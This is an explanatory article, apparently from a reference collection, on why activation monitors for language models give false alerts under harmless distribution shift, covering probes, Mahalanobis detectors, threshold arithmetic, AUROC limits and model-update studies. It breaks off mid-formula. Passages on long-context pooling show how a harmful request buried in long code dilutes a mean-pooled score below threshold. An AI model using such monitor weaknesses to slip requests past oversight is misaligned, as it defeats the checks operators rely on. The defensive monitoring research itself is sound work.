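# False positives from benign distribution shift in neural network activation monitors

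## Activation monitors, thresholds and false positives

An activation monitor reads a language model's internal states while the model runs, turns them into a score, and raises an alert when the score passes a fixed threshold. Developers use these monitors to catch requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons, among other things. Google DeepMind has put them into user-facing versions of its Gemini models, and Anthropic has built one into the safeguards around Claude Sonnet 4.5. An alert on a harmless input is a false positive. Depending on the system, it may block an answer, trigger a slower and more expensive check, or go to a human reviewer.

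A monitor can produce false positives when an input is harmless but differs from the harmless inputs the developers had when they built the monitor. This difference is called benign distribution shift. Understanding why it matters requires knowing what the monitor reads and where its threshold comes from.

### What the monitor reads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In a mid-sized open model such as Llama 3 8B, the vector has 4,096 entries. Single entries are rarely interpretable, but a simple classifier can recover a good deal of information from the whole vector. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced such classifiers to study what happens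 inside a neural network, and their use in monitoring deployed models came later.

Activation monitors are appealing mostly because they add little computation. A model already computes its activations to produce an answer, so the only extra computation is the classifier that reads them, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that a classifier reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the text through a separate small model, Gemma 3 4B, takes about 8 billion, or some 20,000 times as many.

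Because the monitor needs so little compute, an operator can check every token of every conversation. The monitor's error rate then applies to all traffic, nearly all of which is harmless.

### One prompt through a linear probe

The most common monitor is a probe, a small classifier that developers train on activations with labelled examples. The simplest version is linear. Kramár and colleagues include in their test data harmless security questions that resemble attacks, one of which asks how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Shorten that question to "Explain the Equifax breach", treat each word as one token, and pretend that an activation has three entries instead of thousands. (The numbers that follow are invented.)

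The probe has one weight for each entry of the activation, say 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0. For each token, it multiplies each entry by its weight and adds the products. If the activation at "breach" is (0.6, 0.1, 1.1), that token's score is 0.3 − 0.1 + 2.2 = 2.4. Suppose the scores of the other three tokens are −0.5, −0.2 and 0.7.

The monitor combines these four token scores into one score for the input, using a rule called pooling. Averaging them gives 0.6, while taking the highest gives 2.4. With a threshold of 1.0, the maximum monitor raises an alert on this harmless sentence and the averaging monitor does not, although both use the same weights.

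In symbols, the averaging version computes

s = (1/n) · Σ w·xⱼ

where n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the activation at token j and w is the list of weights. The monitor raises an alert when s is greater than the threshold τ. Kramár and colleagues also add a constant and squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1. This changes the scale on which they express the threshold and leaves the order of the scores alone.

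To train a monitor, developers run labelled prompts through the model and adjust the monitor's weights until the harmful prompts score high and the harmless ones low. The weights can end up tracking any feature that separates the two sets of examples, even one unrelated to harm. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) encountered a version of this problem in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They wanted a probe for conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as those involving medical advice, and they had another language model write the training examples. The first batch relied too heavily on particular words to signal high or low stakes. They changed how they generated the examples and removed those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort because of words like "minor" or "trivial".

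McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules: the mean, the maximum, the last token, two kinds of weighted average, and the highest average over any short window of text. The mean and the weighted averages did best overall, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. The maximum is better suited to finding one harmful sentence in a long document, but it lets a single token determine the score. Cunningham and colleagues warn that without averaging, one token with a spuriously high activation can flag an entire text, so they smooth their scores over 16 tokens in training.

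*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to set a monitor's threshold, which is to score a set of harmless prompts, choose a tolerable share of false alerts, and place the threshold so that exactly this share of the scores exceeds it. With 200 prompts and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold goes just below the ten highest scores. The monitor therefore has a 5% false positive rate on those 200 prompts, but its rate on other people's prompts is unknown until someone measures it.

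### Counting the errors

Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. The counts below are again invented.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Harmful prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| All prompts | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alert: 999 of 99,900, or 1%. The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that raise one, here 80%. The base rate is the share of traffic that is harmful, here 0.1%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct: 80 of 1,079, or about 7%. A reviewer will therefore find one real case in every thirteen or fourteen alerts, on average. Precision is low despite the seemingly respectable false-positive rate because harmful prompts are so rare that 1% of the harmless prompts far outnumber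 80% of the harmful ones.

The table counts prompts. Counting tokens, conversations, agent tasks or users would be equally valid but would give different rates, so a false-positive rate means little without its unit.

Research papers often report none of these rates and instead give the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means guessing. For example, if the harmful cases score 3 and 5 and the harmless ones score 1, 2 and 4, the harmful case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

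That calculation doesn't use a threshold, which is a serious limitation for anyone who has to run the monitor. With a threshold of 4.5, none of the three harmless cases raises an alert. If every score rises by 3, the ranking and the AUROC of 0.83 stay the same, but two of the three harmless cases now exceed the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026) make this point about updates to the underlying model in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, and the arithmetic is the same whatever shifts the scores.

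A monitor with a high AUROC can also detect poorly at the thresholds operators can use in practice. The probe design that McKenzie and colleagues chose had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but on the test data their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, notes that operators deploy a score, an aggregation rule and a threshold, not an AUROC. The paper describes a monitor for hidden malicious instructions in an AI agent's tool results that had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 harmful cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives.

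### Probes and anomaly detectors

A probe needs examples of harm, which is a problem because new kinds of attack keep appearing. Developers can instead fit an anomaly detector to normal activations alone and use it to score how far a new input lies from them. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, sum up the contrast as "is this safe?" versus "is this something I've seen before?"

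A standard way to measure that distance is the Mahalanobis distance. Developers compute the average μ of the normal activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. The distance of a new activation x is then

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

In effect, this measures each deviation in units of the normal spread. A step of 3 adds very little along a direction where normal activations vary by 10, but a great deal along one where they vary by 0.1, even if that direction has nothing to do with harm.

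Probes are usually more accurate than anomaly detectors when labels are available, so anomaly detectors are mainly useful for harms that nobody has labelled yet. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on six models. A linear probe reached an AUROC between 0.97 and 0.99, while their two proposed anomaly detectors ranged from 0.76 to 0.94. The accuracy of anomaly detectors can also vary widely between subjects. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly for some named characters and by a faulty rule of thumb for others, then fitted detectors to the correct behaviour only. Several detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic but close to chance on other subjects.

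For false positives, what matters is what earns a high score. A probe gives one to inputs that resemble its harmful examples along the direction it has learned. Unfamiliar but harmless text may or may not do so. An anomaly detector gives a high score to unfamiliarity itself, so harmless novelty sets it off by design. Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili and ran them past a classifier trained on labelled conversations, with the threshold at a 1% false-positive rate on familiar material. It flagged none of them. After they added a Mahalanobis detector to the score, the combination flagged 98.4%. (The classifier was a fine-tuned language model, so the result does not show that a probe would have done equally well.)

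### Benign distribution shift

Benign distribution shift is a difference between the harmless inputs used to train a monitor or set its threshold and the harmless inputs it receives in deployment.

The broader machine-learning term for this is covariate shift, which *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) defines as a change in the inputs while the rule that assigns labels to them stays fixed. In image classification, for example, a blurry photo of a dog is still a photo of a dog (*OpenOOD v1.5*, 2023). Yang, Zhou and Liu argue in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) that a good detector should flag images with new meaning but tolerate changes in appearance. That is also a reasonable goal for a language-model monitor.

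Some ordinary cases:

- A developer pastes in an entire code repository and asks where the bug is. The monitor's training prompts were a few paragraphs long.
- Someone asks for a recipe in Swahili, and the monitor has only seen English.
- A programmer wants help with a sorting function, but the harmless examples were all everyday chat.
- A hurried user types on a phone, with typos and no question mark.
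- A student talks through network security over twenty messages and never asks for anything harmful.

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) reports that a single wrong keystroke rotates the activation at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, although the message keeps its meaning. The paper cites earlier work that found typos or grammatical slips in over 40% of real user inputs.

Tehabsim and colleagues show that even an ordinary shift in harmless prompts can push a probe's false-positive rate well above its target. They set a linear probe's threshold to a 5% false-positive rate on Dolly, a collection of curated instructions, and then ran it on harmless prompts that real people had sent to chatbots. Across four models and two collections of such prompts, the probe flagged between 12% and 26%. Some overshoot is expected because they set the threshold with only 200 prompts, but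 they estimate that chance would plausibly explain a rate of up to about 9%. The "harmless" labels in one collection were assigned automatically, so a few of those alerts may have been correct, but removing the prompts with obvious signs of an attack made little difference.

### Three things that look similar

The number of alerts can jump because of benign shift or because the share of harmful traffic has risen, a change statisticians call label shift or prior probability shift. If 1,000 of the 100,000 prompts in the table were harmful instead of 100, with the same error rates, alerts would rise from 1,079 to 1,790 and precision would rise from 7% to 45%. If the number of harmful prompts stayed at 100 but a benign shift raised the false-positive rate to 5%, alerts would rise to 5,075 and precision would fall below 2%. The alert count increases in both cases, so someone has to review a sample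 of the alerts to tell them apart.

An attack is a deliberate attempt to get a harmful request past the monitor, and it lowers the detection rate when it succeeds. Kramár and colleagues test for false positives on four sets of harmless prompts and for misses on five separate sets of harmful ones. Harmless prompts and attacks can look similar. Their long harmless prompts and long attacks both consist mostly of ordinary code, but the attacks also contain a harmful request before, after or within the code. An operator who treats all very long prompts as benign shift and loosens the monitor for them therefore makes it easier for attackers to get harmful requests through in long prompts.

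Finally, operators deliberately allow some alerts on harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system whose first stage checks only whether content relates to biology and sends any that does to a more careful classifier. A pupil's question about photosynthesis triggers the first stage, as intended. Kramár and colleagues are more mildly tolerant of false positives when they choose a threshold. They minimise a weighted sum in which the false-positive rate on everyday traffic has a weight of 50, the rate of missed attacks 5, and the false-positive rate on harmless questions that resemble attacks only 2. They say that occasional alerts on such questions are acceptable. Developers can count the alerts that a broad policy of this kind produces before launch, because these alerts also occur on their own test data. Benign shift produces alerts that were missing from that data, at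 a rate the developers did not choose.

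## How a harmless change in activations moves the false-positive rate

A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate lies in the upper tail of the harmless scores. Many harmless scores fall just below it, so a modest upward shift in all the scores can multiply the number of false positives. The increase depends mainly on how far the average harmless score has moved and how much the spread of the scores has grown.

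### The arithmetic for a probe

Suppose a probe's scores on harmless inputs are roughly normal, meaning bell-shaped, with mean m and standard deviation s. The false-positive rate at threshold T is then

FPR = 1 − Φ((T − m)/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The fraction (T − m)/s is the distance from the average harmless score to the threshold, counted in standard deviations.

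Suppose harmless inputs have a mean score of m = 0 and a standard deviation of s = 1 on the day the developers choose the threshold T. Setting T = 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%. If the mean score of harmless inputs later rises to 0.5, the threshold is 1.83 standard deviations above the mean and the rate becomes 3.4%. With a mean of 1, the rate is 9.2%. If the mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation rises to 1.5, the threshold is 1.55 standard deviations above the mean and the rate is 6%.

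| Harmless scores | Threshold set for 5% | Threshold set for 1% | Threshold set for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As on the first day | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Mean rises to 0.5 | 12.6% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Mean rises to 1 | 26% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Standard deviation rises to 1.5 | 13.6% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| Mean rises to 0.5 and standard deviation to 1.5 | 22.3% | 11.1% | 4.2% |

Strict thresholds suffer the larger multiples. When the mean rises to 1, the false-positive rate grows about fivefold at the 5% threshold, ninefold at the 1% threshold and eighteenfold at the 0.1% threshold. This is awkward for operators, who choose strict thresholds precisely because they can't afford many false alerts. (A monitor that alerts on the highest-scoring token of a long conversation has a further problem, since each token is another chance to cross the line.)

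Often only part of the traffic changes. If a tenth of harmless inputs shift by one standard deviation and the rest don't, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 9.2%, or about 1.8%. An operator who watches only the overall rate sees it rise by less than a factor of two, while the users who send the shifted inputs get about nine times as many false alerts as before.

For a linear probe, it is easy to work out which changes in activations matter. The score is w·x, so if the average harmless activation moves by a vector d, the average score moves by

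w·d = |w| |d| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the movement and the probe's weights. Movement at right angles to the weights leaves the average score alone, however long it is. Movement along the weights goes straight into the score, and its sign matters: a harmless shift towards the harmful side adds false positives, while one in the opposite direction removes them.

### Why the AUROC can stay the same

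The example can be extended to harmful inputs, whose scores are also normal, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. At T = 2.33 the monitor catches 75% of them, and the AUROC is 0.98. If every score, harmful and harmless, rises by 1, the false-positive rate increases from 1% to 9.2% and the detection rate from 75% to 95%. The AUROC stays at 0.98 because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order. A developer who checks only the AUROC and the detection rate would conclude that the monitor had improved.

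The AUROC also stays the same under any other change that keeps the scores in order, including one that stretches them all away from a common point. Only a change that affects harmful and harmless inputs differently can lower it. If the harmless scores rise by 1 and the harmful ones stay where they are, the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.92. The drop is visible, but 0.92 is still respectable and does not reflect the ninefold rise in false positives. The developer would also see the drop only if the test set included the new kind of harmless input, since the original test set would still give 0.98.

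### The same prompts through an updated model

Shire and Kim produced this failure in real models by holding the prompts fixed and changing the model. For each pair of models, they trained linear probes on the older one, using a pool of 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, and set the threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. They then ran the same test prompts through the newer model and applied the old probe and threshold to its activations. They tested 16 public updates to open models of up to 9 billion parameters, two of them on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 combinations of update and dataset, or cells. Because a 1% threshold depends on a few high-scoring prompts, they redrew the split between threshold-setting and test prompts 1,000 times and averaged the results.

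The largest rise came when Mistral-7B v0.1, a base model that only continues text, gave way to its instruction-tuned version. The false-positive rate went from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC fell by 0.0058, and it moved no further than that in any of the 18 cells. Five of the cells show the range of outcomes:

| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old (1% threshold) | Same, 5% threshold | Detection rate at 1% threshold | AUROC |
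|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to its instruct version | 17.4 | 5.2 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B to its instruct version | 6.8 | 3.0 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 1.8 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last post-training step | 1.06 | 1.05 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

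(The ratios are averages over the 1,000 splits, which is why the first is 17.4 and not 15.12 divided by 1.01.)

In the first three rows the detection rate rose along with the false-positive rate, as it does in the worked example when all the scores move up together. The detection rate also rose in all ten cells where the false-positive rate at least doubled. In the last row the scores moved down, which removed nearly all of the false positives but also half of the detections. The AUROC barely changed in either case, so an operator could not have used it to tell which had happened. Shire and Kim applied criteria from an earlier benchmark, under which a probe is stale if its AUROC drops by 0.05 or ends below 0.70, and none of the 18 cells met either one.

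The rate stayed within a factor of two in the other seven cells. Eight of the ten doublings came from the first nine cells, most of which compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version. Two came from the other nine, where nearly all the models were already instruction-tuned. The experiment can't establish that instruction tuning causes most of the increase in false positives, because the researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups.

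The results were worse still for harmless questions that sound dangerous. Shire and Kim ran the probes on 250 such questions from the XSTest test set. A probe reading layer 16 of Mistral-7B flagged 5.3% of them before the update to the instruct version and 48% after it.

Testing how similar the old and new activations are would not have given a reliable warning either. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the false-positive rate roughly tripled, even though a standard similarity measure, on which 1 is a perfect match, was at least 0.993 at every layer tested. This is possible because w·d depends on the probe's weights, which a general similarity measure does not take into account.

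Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 themselves, so they could measure the angle between the movement in activations and the probe's weights. After 25 training steps on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the average harmless activation had moved by 28.9, in units of each entry's own standard deviation. The cosine between that movement and the weights was −0.001, so almost none of it affected the probe's score. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset, the activation had moved by 51.2 with a cosine of 0.041. Although the angle was still nearly 88 degrees, the activation moved about 2.1 units along the weights, compared with 0.04 for Alpaca. At the worst-affected layer, the false-positive rate reached 21 times its target after the safety training and 1.6 times after Alpaca. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training may push harmless prompts towards the side the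 probe treats as harmful, but they don't claim to have proven this, and they trained each version only once.

### Mean and spread explain most of the change

The Mistral update seems to have spread the scores out as well as raised their mean. If the scores were normally distributed and only the mean had risen, a shift large enough to raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 15% at the stricter threshold would have raised it from 5% to about 36% at the looser one. The measured rate at the looser threshold was about 26%.

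Shire and Kim's two-moment model allows for both. It takes every harmless score x from before the update and moves it to

μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. It then counts how many of the moved scores reach the old threshold. This keeps the original shape of the distribution, so it doesn't require the scores to be normal. That helps because thresholds sit in the tail, where real scores often depart from the bell curve. In eight of the first nine cells, the 99th percentile of the updated harmless scores was higher than a normal distribution would put it.

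For the second group of updates, the researchers registered their predictions before they had any evaluation scores. The model predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cells (nine updates at seven layers each). A version that changed the mean but not the spread did so in 73%. These figures somewhat overstate how well both versions predict, because the rate hardly changed in most cells and "no change" would have been a good guess. In the 22 cells where the rate did change, the full model was within a factor of 1.5 in 77% and the mean-only version in 41%.

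The two-moment model explains a change after the fact, because it uses the new scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it estimates. To make a practical check, Shire and Kim took the mean and standard deviation from the stored prompts used to set the threshold, put them into the normal formula above, and tested the estimated rate on other prompts. Across all the layers they examined in the first group, this check flagged 91.8% of the damaged cells, meaning those where the rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly passed 89.8% of the rest. A rule based on AUROC flagged 1.9% of the damaged cells. A standard statistical test for any difference between the old and new scores flagged 96.6% of them but passed only 54.3% of the undamaged cells, since scores can change a great deal without many of them crossing the threshold. When an operator finds that the rate has moved, resetting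 the threshold on stored harmless prompts can bring it back to target.

### From updated models to new inputs

These results concern a change of model, whereas benign distribution shift is a change of input. The formula still applies because it depends only on where the harmless scores lie, and the warning about AUROC still applies too. The sizes of the effects don't carry over, so a rise to 15% after a Mistral update doesn't predict how Swahili or source code will affect a probe. An update also affects all traffic, but a new kind of harmless input may shift only its own scores and leave attack scores unchanged.

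The experiment by Tehabsim and colleagues looks at a change in the inputs instead. Their linear probe's false-positive rate rose from a target of 5% to between 12% and 26%. If the spread of the scores had stayed the same, this would correspond to a rise in the mean score of between half a standard deviation and one standard deviation.

The researchers' choice of data may be part of the cause. They set the threshold on Dolly prompts, and the probe had been trained on other prompts from the same collection as harmless examples. Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, so the threshold was too low for real users' prompts. Developers can easily make this mistake because they often hold back some of the training data to set a threshold. A larger sample of Dolly prompts would not have solved the problem. When the researchers calibrated another detector on a sample of real users' prompts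 no larger than the Dolly sample, its false-positive rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold.

The false-positive rate can also fall. HiddenDetect, another detector in the same study, flagged only 2.6% and 1.6% of the two collections of real prompts on Mistral, at the threshold meant to give a rate of 5%.

David and colleagues found signs of similar offsets across a much wider range of inputs. They trained probes on all but one of 29 datasets, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. For a small neural-network probe, the AUROC averaged 0.84 within individual datasets but fell to 0.75 when they pooled the scores from all of them. Pooling adds comparisons between harmful inputs in one dataset and harmless inputs in another, and the probes misranked more of those pairs. Some of the mismatch may arise because a different probe scored each dataset. But a deployed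 monitor usually applies the same threshold to all inputs, so offsets between kinds of input lead to uneven false-positive rates.

### Anomaly detectors add up every direction

A probe's score does not change when activations move at right angles to its weights. An anomaly detector based on the Mahalanobis distance responds to movement in every direction, which is why people use one but also why it produces false positives. When the directions are independent, the squared distance is the sum of the squared deviations from the average along each direction, measured in standard deviations. Because the deviations are squared, one above the average counts as much as an equal one below it.

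Suppose harmless activations vary independently and normally in 100 directions, and a monitor measures their squared distance from the average, in units of standard deviation. This squared distance averages 100 and exceeds 135.8 about 1% of the time, so the developers set the threshold there. Now suppose the average of new harmless inputs shifts by half a standard deviation in every direction, while their spread stays the same. The shift would be hard to notice in any single direction, since ordinary inputs often vary by more than that. But each direction adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the average squared distance, which rises from 100 to 125, and about a quarter of the new harmless inputs exceed the threshold.

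The effect on a linear probe would depend on the angle between its weights and the shift. If the weights were at right angles to the shift, the false-positive rate would stay at 1%. If they pointed in a random direction, the mean score would typically move by about half a standard deviation, which would raise the rate to 3.4% if the score moved towards the threshold or lower it to 0.2% if it moved away. Only a probe whose weights lay close to the direction of the shift would do worse than the anomaly detector.

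If the same half-standard-deviation shift occurs in 1,000 directions, the anomaly detector flags over 99% of harmless inputs. The shift's contribution to the squared distance grows in proportion to the number of directions, while the random variation in that distance grows only with the square root. Greater variety among harmless inputs has a similar effect. If the standard deviation in each of 100 directions grows by 10%, the detector flags about 19% of harmless inputs, while a probe whose threshold originally gave 1% false positives would flag 1.7%. Real activations are neither independent nor exactly normal, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and don't predict any particular system's error rate. But small differences can still add up across activations with thousands of entries.

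### Tests of anomaly detectors on language models

These detectors can work well when developers calibrate them on the right kind of harmless input. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) measured how much the activation at the last token changes from each layer to the next. They scored each change by its distance from normal, combined the scores across layers into a single Mahalanobis distance, and set the threshold using only clean examples. On four models, the detector caught every prompt injection in which an email or coding question contained a hidden text instruction to do something other than the user's task. It also caught 92% to 100% of one well-known family of role-play jailbreaks.

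The false-positive rate was above its 10% target in all three groups of tests: 12.5% to 15.7% for backdoors, 13% to 22% for jailbreaks and 13% to 19% for prompt injections. Min and colleagues attribute this to chance variation in a calibration set of only 200 examples. But chance should also push some of these average rates below the target, so there may be a bias too. When they scored each calibration example, they left it out of the final covariance estimate but still included it in the averages and standard deviations used to compute that estimate. This would make the calibration examples look slightly more normal than new inputs and set the threshold a little too low.

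That overshoot occurred even though the calibration and test examples were of the same kind. Calibration on general instructions did not transfer at all to emails or coding questions, so the researchers had to refit the detector on clean examples from each setting for the prompt-injection tests.

Their results also suggest that the detector responds more readily to unusual framing than to harm. It flagged only 27% of plainly worded harmful requests on Llama-3-8B, but 92% on the larger Qwen2.5-14B. A supervised detector that also read the models' internal states reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on these requests on all four models. The internal states therefore contained the information needed to identify the requests, but distance from normal was a poor way to extract it from the smaller models.

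Feng and colleagues found a sharper mismatch between novelty and harm. Their combination of a trained classifier and a Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili but only 1.8% of conversations in which an assistant wrote insecure code, though the training data contained neither. They suggest that a model's activations can blur distinctions that did not matter in training, so an input that looks very unusual to a person may produce activations close to those of normal inputs.

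Across seven kinds of misbehaviour absent from the training data, the detector did raise the average detection rate, from 38.8% to 44.8%, and it raised the rate on jailbreaks from 46.3% to 64.7%. The researchers had given the distance as much weight as they could without catching fewer familiar harmful conversations. To keep the test fair, they chose this weight without using any unfamiliar data, so nothing in the procedure limited false positives on harmless but unfamiliar conversations. Replacing the Mahalanobis distance with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, raised the average detection rate almost as much, to 43.1%, and flagged 10.9% of the Swahili conversations, far fewer than the Mahalanobis distance did.

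Mechanistic anomaly detection, a related field, tries to flag cases where a model reaches its answer by an unusual internal process, even if the answer looks ordinary. This is harder than spotting strange text. In an earlier version of the data that Johnston and colleagues used, the model answered correctly for one character's name and followed a faulty rule of thumb for another, so a detector could do well just by reacting to an unfamiliar name. When the researchers used many names and tested on new ones, detection got worse or did not improve on all but one dataset. Some of the earlier success had apparently come from this harmless difference in wording.

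Mahalanobis detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B, and the gap between the models was far wider on some subjects. On questions about city populations, the average across detectors was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, which is no better than guessing. The science questions accidentally tested benign shift, because almost all the correct answers were "true" in the easy questions used to fit the detectors and "false" in the hard ones used to test them. The average AUROC on Mistral was 0.52 for these questions, even though the activations for the two behaviours were well separated. Johnston and colleagues think the change in answers may partly explain the low score.

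More elaborate detectors have not solved this problem. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, EleutherAI tested methods that estimate how much each internal component contributes to the model's answer, but none consistently beat detectors that read only the activations. In *MAD Research Update 2*, the group tested two more approaches, one that models the full distribution of activations and one that breaks activations into simpler features. Both performed about as well as the Mahalanobis distance, and the group called its results on Llama discouraging.

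EleutherAI found in the first update that scoring whole batches of inputs worked better than scoring them one at a time. This makes sense statistically, because averaging over 100 independent inputs cuts the random variation to a tenth, so a small shift common to all of them stands out, whether or not it is harmful. If a company's users all start pasting in spreadsheets, a batch detector can raise a high-confidence alert without giving the operator any way to tell the spreadsheets from an attack.

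## Long contexts and multi-turn dialogue

Developers usually train monitors on prompts of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, but Gemini accepts about a million, enough for several code repositories at once. Training on such long inputs takes a lot of compute, so a monitor may not be run on a very long prompt until deployment. Even if every token in that prompt is as benign as those in the training data, the pooling rule can combine them into a score unlike any the developers saw in testing.

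### What length does to an average and to a maximum

Suppose harmless tokens score 0 on average, tokens in a 50-token harmful request average 4, and the threshold is 1.0. In a 100-token prompt containing the request, the mean is 2.0 and the monitor raises an alert. If the user surrounds the same request with code until the prompt is 900,000 tokens long, the mean falls to 50 × 4 / 900,000, or about 0.0002. At that length, the request would have to be 225,000 tokens long to reach the threshold.

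A monitor that averages token scores tends to flag either almost all long harmless inputs of a given kind or almost none. If token scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 100 tokens would have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the mean of 900,000 tokens would have one of about 0.001. The mean of a long input would therefore be very close to the typical score for that kind of text. If code averages 0.3, below the threshold, the monitor will almost never flag a long code prompt. If code averages 1.1, above it, the monitor will flag practically all of them. Averaging therefore stops a few unlucky tokens from causing a false positive on a long input, but it doesn't prevent false positives on text whose typical score is too high.

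If a monitor uses the maximum token score, extra tokens can raise the score but never lower it. A harmful request keeps its high score however much code surrounds it, and so does any harmless token that happens to score high. In a conversation, if the monitor takes the maximum over all messages so far, a false alert on the third message persists through every later message unless the operator resets the score. A mean score can fall back below the threshold as the conversation continues.

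### The chance that at least one token crosses

Let p be the probability that a single harmless token scores above the threshold. The token stays below it with probability 1 − p. If the n tokens of a prompt are independent, they all stay below it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of an alert is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−np). With a per-token rate of one in a million, the monitor flags 0.1% of harmless prompts at 1,000 tokens, 1% at 10,000, 9.5% at 100,000 and about 59% at 900,000.

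Tokens in the same text are not independent, of course, since each activation depends on the tokens before it. Without any assumption about how they depend on each other, the chance of an alert still lies between two bounds:

p ≤ P(alert) ≤ min(1, np)

The lower bound holds because an alert occurs whenever the first token crosses the threshold. The upper bound holds because adding up the n tokens' probabilities counts every crossing at least once. For 900,000 tokens, each with a one-in-a-million chance of crossing, the bounds are 0.0001% and 90%. The alert rate equals the lower bound if all the tokens cross together or not at all, and the upper bound if no prompt contains more than one crossing.

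In practice, crossings probably come in clusters, for example when a suspicious-looking function name recurs throughout a file or an explanation of a security flaw runs for a paragraph. If each cluster contains ten crossings on average, a prompt has about a tenth as many independent chances to raise an alert, and the rate at 900,000 tokens drops from 59% to about 8.6%. With clusters of 100, it drops to 0.9%.

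Crossings can also concentrate in certain prompts. Suppose one in ten harmless prompts covers a subject on which ten tokens in a million cross the threshold, and tokens in the other prompts never cross. The average is still one in a million, but at 900,000 tokens the monitor flags nearly all the prompts on that subject and no others, or about 10% overall. The operator gets far fewer false positives than the 59% expected if crossings were spread evenly, but people who work on that subject get an alert almost every time.

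Correlation usually helps, then, but it doesn't make the threshold easier to set. To keep the rate at 1% for prompts of 900,000 independent tokens, p has to be about 1.1 in 100 million. A developer with 200 harmless prompts of 1,000 tokens each would expect to see 0.002 crossings at that value of p, so they would have to extrapolate to set the threshold. If token scores are normally distributed, the threshold only has to rise from 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 1% at 1,000 tokens, to 5.6. But Shire and Kim found heavier tails in the scores of whole prompts, and if token scores have heavy tails too, the threshold may have to rise much further.

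### Five pooling rules

Most practical rules for combining token scores are designed to detect a short harmful passage without letting one stray token determine the result. Kramár and colleagues compared several of them on Gemini. The mean is (1/n) · Σ sⱼ, where sⱼ is the score of token j.

The moving-average probe uses the same weights, which the researchers train with the mean. In use, it keeps a running score

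mⱼ = α·sⱼ + (1 − α)·mⱼ₋₁, with m₀ = 0

and reports the highest value that mⱼ reaches. With α = 0.5, the current token counts for half, the one before it for a quarter, and the last four tokens together for 94%. That makes it close to a maximum. With the invented token scores for "Explain the Equifax breach", the running score ends at 1.3, above the threshold of 1.0, although the mean is only 0.6.

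An attention probe learns which tokens deserve weight. A small neural network first turns each activation xⱼ into a shorter vector yⱼ. Each of the probe's "heads" then has two learned vectors, a query q that sets the weight of a token and a value v that sets its score. The output is the sum over heads of

Σ exp(q·yⱼ)·(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ)

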